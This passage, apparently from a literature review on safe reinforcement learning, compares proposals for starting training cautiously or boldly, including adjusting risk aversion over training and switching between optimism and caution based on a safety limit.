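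Gehring and Precup suggest reducing the weight on controllability as the learner improves, and Law suggests adjusting risk aversion during training, but neither tested the idea. None of these papers compares starting cautiously with starting boldly on the same task. The evidence for starting boldly comes from simulators, where an early failure wastes only computing time, while RACER's results come from a task where failures interrupt learning and the car can improve gradually. Instead of a fixed schedule, McCarthy and colleagues propose that the learner switch between optimism and caution depending on whether it is meeting its safety limit.
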